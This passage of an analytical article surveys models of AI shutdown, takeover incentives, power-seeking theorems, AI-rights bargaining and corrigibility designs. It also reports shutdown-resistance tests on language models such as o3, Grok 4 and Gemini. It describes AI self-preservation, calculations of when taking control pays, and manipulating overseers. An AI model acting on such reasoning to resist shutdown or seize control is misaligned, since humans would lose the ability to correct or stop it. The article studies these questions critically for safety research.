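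The prospect of future bookings can also give Robbie a reason to ask. Suppose it makes one booking a month, a veto stops only that month's booking, and Harriet will stop using Robbie for good if it ever bypasses her. Robbie must choose between 40 points once and 36 points every month. It asks if it values a payoff next month at more than a tenth of the same payoff today. But Robbie has this reason to ask only while Harriet can still dismiss it. If successfully bypassing her once put Robbie permanently beyond her control, it would get 40 points a month instead of 36, and the 90% threshold would apply however much it cared about the future (own calculation).

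### When taking control is permanent

The model by Saklakov, described earlier, covers this permanent case. With a reward r per step, a discount factor γ and a probability p of shutdown at each step, the AI takes control if the one-off cost C of doing so is below a critical value:

C* = r · [γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))].

The table gives C* in steps' worth of reward. Saklakov calculates the values 48.8 and 3.7, and the others are own calculations.

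| Discount factor γ | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.8 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 908 | 989 |

Where C* is below 0, the AI would not take control even if C were 0, because doing so uses up a step in which it could have earned its reward. Saklakov also finds that when C is 0, the AI takes control if the discount factor γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance of shutdown. This threshold is about 0.91 when p is 1%.

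No fixed penalty deters a patient enough AI from taking permanent control, because the value of that control grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the value of remaining under human control never exceeds r/p (own calculation).

These results change if an attempt can fail. Suppose that failure leads to shutdown and that C is 0. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the AI needs a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If p is 0.1%, the required chance rises to 92% (own calculation). An AI that people rarely shut down therefore has less reason to resist them.

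Saklakov then lets the humans respond by trusting the AI or shutting it down first. The theorem says a peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI would lose by taking control. That goes too far, because peace is still an equilibrium if the AI would neither gain nor lose, since neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. But such a peace would be fragile. If an AI with γ = 0.99 would have to give up 60 steps' reward to take control, it accepts a 1% risk of shutdown but not a 10% risk (own calculation). Human distrust could therefore give the AI the motive to take control that people feared. Saklakov concludes that an AI must be aligned and that people must be able to see that it is.

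### Do most goals favor avoiding shutdown?

Saklakov also claims that an AI would have a reason to take control under "almost all" reward functions, unless its designers had built in an aversion to doing so. The claim rests on a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They study an AI that moves among a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward for being in each one. They define its power in a state, roughly, as how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. An AI that has been shut down has little power because it can't reach any other state.

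In their main example, the AI can remain permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If all the rewards are different and are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of the orders. An AI that maximizes its average reward over time therefore avoids shutdown in at least the other three-quarters (own calculation).

Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean at least half of such rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure for this example to at least three-quarters. It suggests that the share could be far higher where an AI has many alternatives, and that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice for Pac-Man. Saklakov's model has only two permanent end states, shutdown and AI control, so the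 same counting would support "half", not "almost all" (own calculation).

The claim also conflicts with Saklakov's own critical cost. An AI can prefer to keep running without being willing to give up unlimited reward to do so. If taking control means giving up 50 steps' reward, an AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown is better off under human control.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even the original theorem reveals little about what real AIs would do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, showing that power would be useful to AIs isn't enough to show that they would disempower humanity. One would also have to show that they want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment.

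He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. Once the AI enters the network, it can never leave, and it spends its time on things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Designers could then make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated AI would treat Dreamland as little different from shutdown, then counting states doesn't predict its behavior well.

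Thorstad's most basic objection is that an AI acts on the reward function it has, regardless of what it would do if that function were rearranged. Predicting its behavior from Turner and colleagues' theorem would require a further reason to think that training could easily have produced one of the rearrangements. Mossakowski and Grass cite the theorem as empirical evidence about reinforcement learning systems, but Turner and colleagues proved it for optimal policies and left extending it to trained systems for future work.

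Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). He thinks the idea may have limited value for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an AI's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He considers the idea more informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. These AIs are also the least deterred by the risk of failure.

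### Could rights make peace worthwhile?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to give an AI more to lose. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack means permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

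| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only their order matters. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth less than 3,000, peace would already be an equilibrium (own calculation). Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, but focus on this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

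They argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help in this game, because the AI already expects humans to shut it down. Robbie does respond to a small penalty, because asking Harriet is worth 36 to it.

Giving an AI a right not to be shut down can make it better off obeying, but whether this works depends on the payoffs. In one version of the game, the right raises the payoff of an AI that obeys while humans exploit it from 0 to 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. The humans get 3,500. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make the AI obey. No transfer would then work, because humans would keep at most 2,999 and they get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own payoff.

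Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but they couldn't enforce a treaty against attacking, because a successful attacker would leave no court to hear the case. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

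Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting between trades is very light. With a discount factor of γ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994 (own calculation). If humans and AIs made billions of trades, as Salib and Goldstein imagine, the time between trades could be short enough to meet this condition.

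Patience therefore makes peace more attractive to the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model, but makes taking control more attractive in Saklakov's. Saklakov's AI keeps earning its full reward after it takes control, whereas Salib and Goldstein's AI loses its trading partner if it fights. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would have anything to offer an AI that it couldn't get without them.

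Salib and Goldstein think AIs might gain from trading with people even if AIs became better than people at every task. An AI that is extremely good at its most valuable work gives up a lot by spending time on anything else, so it could gain by paying people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade would not benefit the AI if, for instance, keeping people alive used energy that the AI valued more than their work.

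They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But people share needs and feelings that an AI might lack, so these findings are only weak evidence about AIs.

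Even if this arrangement succeeded, it would not make an AI accept shutdown. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack in the model, and an AI with these rights could sue over it. Humans would get peace partly by giving up the freedom to switch the AI off at will.

### Can either side rely on the bargain?

Even when trade is possible, both sides attacking is still an equilibrium. Suppose each side chooses once, at the start, between attacking and trading. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, each side does better by trading only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will trade. The threshold is 99.9% if trade is worth 5,001 and about 17% if it is worth 10,000 (own calculation). Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate. They note that cooperation also requires trade to have no known end date, since otherwise each side would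 do better to attack in the last round.

A change in the balance of power makes promises harder to believe. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But humans might expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 90% before the two sides agree on a lasting split. The AI could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less, which would leave humans with at most 28%. Humans would do better to fight now, while they can still expect 40% (own calculation).

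Historians call this kind of pressure a Thucydides Trap. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid it because trade creates new wealth. In this example, resources would have to grow by at least 43% for 28% of the new total to be worth as much to humans as fighting now (own calculation). Trade therefore avoids the trap only if wealth grows fast enough to make up for the humans' shrinking share.

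Rights could also speed up the shift in power by letting an AI accumulate money and computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that a capable AI with conflicting goals would probably attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights delay the conflict, though they accept that a later conflict could be worse for people. To limit this risk, they suggest making the rights conditional on duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest that people invest in defenses. Even an off switch that works only some of the time could help, because it makes an attack riskier. They agree that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

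### Negotiating instead of controlling

Mossakowski and Grass want people to gradually reduce their control over a developing AI, as parents do with a child, and eventually negotiate with it as an independent party. They draw on the philosopher Wolf Totschnig's argument that trying to keep a highly capable AI under control might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Even a brief period in which each side could seriously hurt the other might lead to war.

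Saklakov's model gives this some support because a higher risk of shutdown gives the AI more reason to take control. But looser control could make an attempt to take over more likely to succeed. If looser control raised Robbie's chance of bypassing Harriet from 85% to 95%, a Robbie with a commission of 30 would stop asking (own calculation). The proposal is therefore much safer if people already have good evidence about what the AI wants.

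Mossakowski and Grass also consider alternatives to ordinary equilibria, in which each player pursues its own payoff. One is the correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow recommendations from a shared source. This can't bring peace in Salib and Goldstein's original game, because each side would do better by attacking, no matter what the source recommended. Once trade had made peace an equilibrium, though, a shared recommendation could help by giving both sides a reason to expect peace.

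They also use the Berge equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best one for the other player. Mutual restraint meets this definition even in the prisoner's dilemma, since each side gives the other 3,000 by holding back and 0 by attacking. But either side could gain 2,000 by attacking (own calculation). An AI that held back for this reason would be acting on the humans' payoff instead of its own, which is very close to what the common-payoff models assume.

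## Can deference be built in without a common payoff?

Designers can also try to make an AI defer by changing how it values shutdown. They then don't need to give it the human's payoff for everything else, or find a threat or deal that still works as the AI becomes more capable. Robbie would still try to earn its commission, but it would have a separate reason to leave Harriet in charge.

### Paying the AI for shutdown

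The simplest design gives the AI extra points for being off. Suppose Robbie earns a commission of 30 on each booking and gets k points if Harriet switches it off or it switches itself off. Harriet vetoes 40% of hotels, so asking her is worth 36 + 0.4k to Robbie. Bypassing her is still worth 40, and switching itself off is worth k (own calculation).

| Payment k | Asking is worth, to Robbie | Bypassing is worth, to Robbie | What Robbie does | Harriet's expected payoff |
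|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 40 | Bypasses | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | Bypasses or asks | 10 or 18 |
| 30 | 48 | 40 | Asks | 18 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | Asks or switches itself off | 18 or 0 |
| 80 | 68 | 40 | Switches itself off | 0 |

Any payment between 10 and 60 makes Robbie ask, so the designers don't have to know the commission exactly. For a commission of b, the payment must be between b − 20 and b + 30. A payment of 30 therefore works for any commission from 0 to 50 (own calculation).

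Within that range, Robbie may still want to influence Harriet's answer. With a payment of 10, it would like her to accept hotels worth between −20 and 0 to her. With a payment of 50, it would like her to refuse hotels worth between 0 and 20. Only a payment of 30 removes the conflict, because Robbie then gets 30 points more than Harriet in every outcome. A constant difference doesn't affect Robbie's choices, so the two in effect have a common payoff again (own calculation).

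Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposes a way to set the compensation without understanding the AI's goals. Armstrong imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against people. A chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. The designers adjust the AI's payoff in the worlds where the explosives go off, so that its average there equals its average in the worlds where they don't. Armstrong proves that the probability of an explosion then has no effect on what the AI does before the event, so an AI that rebelled would have no reason to disable the explosives first.

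Armstrong preferred a quantum event partly because its probability stays fixed. But the AI can influence a person's decision to press a button, and that decision often depends on what the AI has done.

### When the payment adjusts itself

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their AI acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal payoff U_N, which is the programmers' possibly flawed first attempt to state their goals, and a shutdown payoff U_S, which rewards it for shutting down. The researchers first prove that if the reward for shutdown is fixed, the AI will give up some of its normal payoff to make a press less likely when that reward is too low, or more likely when it is too high.

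They therefore make the payment depend on the AI's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The AI gets its normal payoff, U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button, and U_S + f(a) if someone does. U_S rewards shutting down, and f(a) makes the AI's expected payoff the same in both cases. After a press, the AI can no longer change f(a), so it maximizes its payoff by shutting down. Before a press, it won't give up any of the normal payoff it expects if nobody presses the button in order to make a press more or less likely.

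The hotels that Harriet allows are worth 60 on average to a Robbie with a commission of 30, so this formula sets the payment for a veto at 60 (own calculation), which is the top of the workable range.

However, the AI can raise the payment by changing when the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But the AI could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average payoff without a press is 10. The payment for a press rises to match that average, so the AI gets 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

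Robbie could do the same with Harriet's vetoes. If it could get her to refuse every hotel worth less than 50 to her, the hotels she allowed would be worth 85 to it on average, and each veto would also give it 85. Its expected payoff would rise from 60 to 85, while hers would fall from 18 to 5.5 (own calculation). Similarly, an AI that can't reach its own button might do something destructive whenever it was doing worse than expected, to get people to shut it down.

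The formula also gives the AI no reason to make its successors obey. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even the smallest loss to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Any harm the machines do after a press lowers U_S, but the formula adds enough utility to make up for it. Until someone presses the button, the AI acts as if nobody ever would, so it would be less useful in any job where it ought to prepare for an interruption, for example by leaving notes for whoever takes over.

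Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend the opposite extreme, an AI that wants to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous. Soares and colleagues object that it might harm or manipulate people to get them to press the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. Such an AI does useful work only while it can't reach its own switch, so people would have to keep the switch away from it.

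### What it takes to stay in control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what a design must achieve for a person to control shutdown. In their model, the AI acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then decides whether to comply. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep someone talking. It could manipulate her into staying, or open a new window after she asked it to stop. They set three conditions:

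- The AI is obedient if it would shut down whenever the human requested it, even in situations where she wouldn't normally do so.
- The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects to do better with the AI off.
- The AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave her with at least 0 on average, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the human's expected payoff with such an AI is at least 0.

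An AI that lacks caution could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose Robbie cancels Harriet's reservation before proposing a hotel, so that refusing would leave her with nowhere to sleep, which is worth −50 to her. She will then accept even the worst hotel. If Robbie's commission is 30, Robbie gets 40 points on average from asking her instead of 36, while her expected payoff falls from 18 to 10 (own calculation).

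The guarantee is modest, since a Robbie that always switched itself off would meet all three conditions and leave Harriet with a payoff of 0. But obedience also protects her if her wishes change. Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even after a change in her values and requests. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive, for every change that leaves her vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures her vigilance.

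An AI that acts correctly on what it knows of someone's values may not have this property. The Robbie in an earlier example reads Harriet's diary and books the hotels she would like without asking. Suppose a family emergency makes every trip worth −20 to her, and the diary doesn't mention it. This Robbie will still book 60% of the hotels, which is worth −12 to her on average, while an obedient Robbie would leave her with 0 (own calculation).

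Carey and Everitt then compare four ways to build such an AI.

| Method | What the AI maximizes | What it achieves | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Its normal payoff, with compensation for shutdown | It obeys the requests that people actually make | Indifference leaves the human vigilant, the AI can still obey whatever it did first, any request is possible, and shutdown is never harmful on average |
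| Causal indifference | Its payoff with a request plus its payoff without one, ignoring its influence on which happens | Shutdown instructability | Indifference leaves the human vigilant and the AI cautious, and some obedient plan exists |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The human's payoff | It shuts down when it should, but not always when told to | The AI knows the human's values and what she has seen, it controls shutdown, and she never requests shutdown needlessly |
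| Constrained optimization | Any task reward, subject to the three conditions | Shutdown instructability | The AI can evaluate the conditions, and some plan meets them |

Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the AI plan for a shutdown request without trying to prevent or cause one. Suppose Robbie loses k points if it fails to stop when told to. With a commission of 30, booking is worth 40 to it if nobody objects. Asking Harriet scores 40 for the case where she doesn't object plus 0 for the case where she tells it to stop, and bypassing her scores 40 − k. Any positive penalty makes Robbie ask, however large its commission (own calculation). The same penalty gives it a reason to build successors that obey.

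But Robbie would have no reason to help Harriet decide well. If the hotel were next to a building site and telling her took any effort, Robbie wouldn't mention it. An AI that shared her payoff would want her to know. Both kinds of indifference therefore assume that the human stays well informed without the AI's help.

Constrained optimization avoids this by requiring the AI to keep her vigilant. However, Carey and Everitt point out that the definitions of vigilance and caution use the human's true payoff. Designers who could write down that payoff could have the AI maximize it, and would need an off switch much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't require full knowledge of her values, such as having other AIs debate a plan in front of her and limiting the AI to actions with small or reversible effects. These may not be enough, because the theorem requires her to be vigilant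 with probability 1.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The AI has five objectives, in this order:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting without her or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI says is true, and −1 otherwise.
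4. Low impact: a penalty for side effects, measured by changes in a set of other goals.
5. The task: an ordinary payoff between −B and +B.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, deference has to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

and similar conditions apply to truthfulness and low impact. Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, which strictly means that no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. Here the weights do that job, which is possible because the task payoff has a limit.

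With a commission of 30, a hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Robbie, so B is 90. If the task has a weight of 1, deference needs a weight above 360. Robbie would gain 4 points on the task by bypassing Harriet but lose more than 720 on deference (own calculation).

In Nayebi's first theorem, which covers a single round, the best plan for such an AI is to wait whenever it can, leave the switch alone, say only true things, avoid side effects, and pursue the task within those limits. This is unsurprising, because the designers have made waiting worth more than anything else the AI could get. But the result doesn't require the AI to share the human's payoff or be unsure of it, and it holds however many mistakes the human makes.

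It would therefore also defer where an AI that shared the human's payoff would not. For example, it would defer to the toddler in the self-driving car, or to Harriet even if she gave the wrong answer 35% of the time. It would also ask about every breakfast. In the File Deletion Game without messages, always asking would lower the human's expected payoff from 7/4 to 1.

To show that the human benefits, Nayebi adds assumptions from Carey and Everitt's work that the human is vigilant and that having the AI off is worth at least 0 to her on average. Nayebi also measures the human's benefit by the AI's task payoff, so this part of the argument still relies on a common payoff. If Harriet judges hotels by her own payoff and makes no mistakes, she gets 18 from this Robbie even if it earns a commission. If she depends on what Robbie tells her, truthfulness may not be enough, because an AI that says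 nothing gets the maximum score for truthfulness. Soares and colleagues warned that an AI with a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that its designers' definition of deception didn't cover.

### What learning errors do to the guarantee

In practice, developers would have to train the AI on all five objectives, and it would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem limits the probability of a failure in one round, where a failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or causing side effects. The limit is

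(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The three Δs are the margins by which the weights meet their conditions. The other terms are the errors in the AI's planning and in its learned objective. If every margin is 10 points and both errors are 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 15% (own calculation). Larger weights widen the margins but also magnify any error in the objectives they multiply.

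Nayebi describes the result in terms of mean-squared error, which is an average, but ε_model has to be at least as large as the error in every situation. An AI could be accurate on nearly every test and still have an error larger than ε_model in a rare situation that nobody had tested.

A third theorem extends the guarantee to several rounds and to copies of the AI, which inherit all five objectives. But it requires each margin to exceed a bound on what the AI could gain or lose in all later rounds, and this bound includes the large weight on deference. No choice of weights can meet the theorem's conditions unless the discount factor is below 1/11, meaning the AI cares less than a tenth as much about the next round as about this one. Even then, the limit on failures multiplies the errors by more than 130 over three rounds and by more than 16,000 over five (own calculation).

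The multi-round guarantee of human benefit is even weaker. It holds only if the task payoff averages B, its maximum, whenever nothing has gone wrong, and even then it allows no error (own calculation). The design might work better than these bounds suggest, but the proof gives little assurance about an AI that plans ahead.

Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate the conditions. Checking for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

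### Giving shutdown absolute priority

A reward for obeying has to be larger than the most the AI could gain by disobeying, which grows with the work it has left. For a Robbie with a commission of 30, a bonus just above 90 is enough for one hotel, but ten hotels require more than 900 (own calculation). An infinite bonus doesn't solve the problem, because infinity plus 90 equals infinity plus 10, so an obedient Robbie would have no reason to prefer a good hotel to a bad one.

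Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the AI two separate scores. It compares options first by whether they follow the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying the instruction. The AI should prefer to be off if the human says "shut down" and on if she doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an AI might not learn this from examples of people's choices. If the examples left out the instruction, for instance, the AI would learn to prefer whichever state, on or off, people preferred more often. They therefore recommend that designers build in the priority of the shutdown instruction and let the AI learn only the rest.

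This design has the same weakness as fixed payments, because it takes Harriet's instruction as given. Robbie gets the same first score for obeying an order to shut down as for obeying an order to continue, so it compares the two situations by how well each serves the task. The hotels that Harriet would veto are worth 10 to Robbie on average, so it would gain by talking her out of vetoing them (own calculation).

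Absolute priority also causes trouble when the AI can't be certain of obeying. If rechecking the off switch made compliance even slightly more likely, Robbie would do that instead of booking a hotel. Soares and colleagues noticed this problem with any demand to preserve shutdown at all costs. Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, for example by keeping a qualified pilot on board in case the autopilot shuts off.

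The other two ingredients in their title help the AI learn what the human wants. Uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes, as in their earlier signalling game. Incomplete preferences let the human have two options without being able to say that either is better. Suppose a hotel is worth +30 to Harriet for its comfort and −30 for its price. If she has to answer yes or no, she may say yes on days when comfort matters slightly more to her and no on other days. She will then seem to Robbie to make random mistakes, and Robbie will stop deferring if it is sure what she wants. If she can answer "I can't compare them", she no longer seems irrational.

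Benavoli and colleagues keep the common payoff, since the AI's only aim throughout is to satisfy the human's preferences. Designers could still give shutdown the same priority in an AI with other goals, because the first score doesn't depend on the AI's goals for its task.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the AI incomplete preferences. He starts from theorems about why shutdown is difficult. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains the first. That theorem assumes, among other things, that the AI has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about tampering with the shutdown button only because of the consequences. Such an AI will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen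 afterward.

Benavoli and colleagues summarize Thornley's second result as saying that an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Thornley also observes that an AI may accept a loss now to control the button later.

He proposes that the AI have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the AI shuts down. Robbie would prefer a good month of work to a bad one, but it would have no preference between any one-month trajectory and any two-month trajectory. This differs from indifference because adding a point to the longer trajectory still wouldn't make Robbie prefer it. If Robbie were indifferent, the extra point would create that preference and again give it a reason to resist shutdown. Designers therefore don't need the exact compensation that utility indifference requires.

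Thornley argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that, under some further conditions, an AI with these preferences will ignore how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose Robbie expects 10 points if someone shuts it down after one month and 30 if it runs for two, and each is equally likely. By giving up 2 points, it could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary Robbie would do this because it would raise its expected payoff from 20 to 26. Thornley's Robbie compares payoffs separately for each length. Resisting shutdown would give it 8 points instead of 10 if it ran for one month and 28 instead of 30 if it ran for two, so it doesn't resist (own calculation).

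Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents this way in small gridworlds (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2025). An agent gets a smaller reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Suppose it plays two rounds and chooses between two lengths in each. Doing as well as possible at the chosen length earns 1 point, or 0.9 if it chose that length in the first round too. Always choosing the same length is worth 1.9 points. An agent that can't remember its first choice does best by choosing at random, which is worth 1.95 on average (own calculation). The trained agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goal effectively at each one. Choosing at random in such simple environments is only indirect evidence that a more capable AI would leave its off switch alone.

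Thornley's design assumes little about the human, who doesn't have to be rational for the AI to leave the button alone. But the AI has to lose something by resisting shutdown. If Robbie could gain even 0.01 points at every length by taking apart its off switch, it would, much as the AI in Carey's last scenario avoided the button.

The design also protects only Harriet's ability to switch Robbie off. If her "no" cancels one booking but leaves Robbie running, the trajectories with and without that booking have the same length, so Robbie has ordinary preferences between them. With a commission of 30, it will book without asking.

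Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make the AI less useful. Suppose one plan is worth 10 points to Harriet whether Robbie runs for one month or two, while another is worth 4 after one month and 20 after two. If there is a 90% chance that Robbie will run for only one month, the first plan is better on average, by 10 points to 5.6. A Robbie that gave both lengths equal weight would choose the second plan (own calculation).

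Thorstad doubts that the shutdown theorems make such designs necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when told to. He argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that whether they are worth it depends on how strongly AIs would otherwise resist shutdown.

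## Does the behaviour of current models show which payoffs they act on?

Researchers can observe whether a model resists shutdown, but they have to infer its payoff, and very different payoffs can produce the same behavior.

Suppose Robbie earns a commission of b, loses s points if Harriet switches it off, and thinks she gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking her lowers both players' payoffs by c. By asking instead of bypassing her, Robbie gains

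8 − 26e − c − (0.4 + 0.2e)(b + s),

where 0.4 + 0.2e is the probability of a veto (own calculation). If Robbie bypasses Harriet, an observer learns only that this number is negative. Either an error rate of 35% or a commission of 30 would be enough by itself. Robbie might also have misread her instructions and concluded that she cared more about getting a room than about being asked.

### Shutdown tests on language models

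The best-known evidence comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They asked thirteen language models to solve a series of math problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the researchers told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

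Stricter wording didn't always reduce resistance to shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with the stricter wording. The difference may come from where the instruction was placed. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually take precedence over a user's message.

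Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk because the models did no serious harm in the test, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions came from one model. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) infers from the differences between companies' models that resistance depends on how developers train language models and isn't inherent in them. It adds that Palisade also observed some resistance when it tested a robot in December 2025.

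### Do unclear instructions explain the resistance?

The models in Palisade's test had two conflicting instructions, since they couldn't finish the problems if they shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines whether they simply didn't know which to put first. The researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of it.

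| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, across roughly 500 runs of each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

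The last version is good evidence against a strong dislike of being switched off, since an AI with that dislike would also resist after finishing its work. But it doesn't rule out a payoff for finishing. A Robbie that earned a commission on each completed booking would also accept shutdown once the booking was made. If it had a stronger incentive to follow clear instructions than to earn the commission, it would behave as Gemini did in all five versions.

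A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the models recognize that avoiding shutdown helps them achieve their goals but currently give more weight to explicit instructions, and that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might be useful. One of the researchers replied that a narrower account is enough to explain the results, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the particular task it has been given. The researcher accepted that a more general tendency to avoid shutdown might exist but no longer considered this test evidence for it.

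Google DeepMind raised the stakes for Gemini only when the instructions were already clear. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.3% for that wording (own calculation). However, a weak preference for survival would be easier to detect by raising the stakes in the version where Gemini complied 84% of the time. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, lists higher stakes among the changes still to try.

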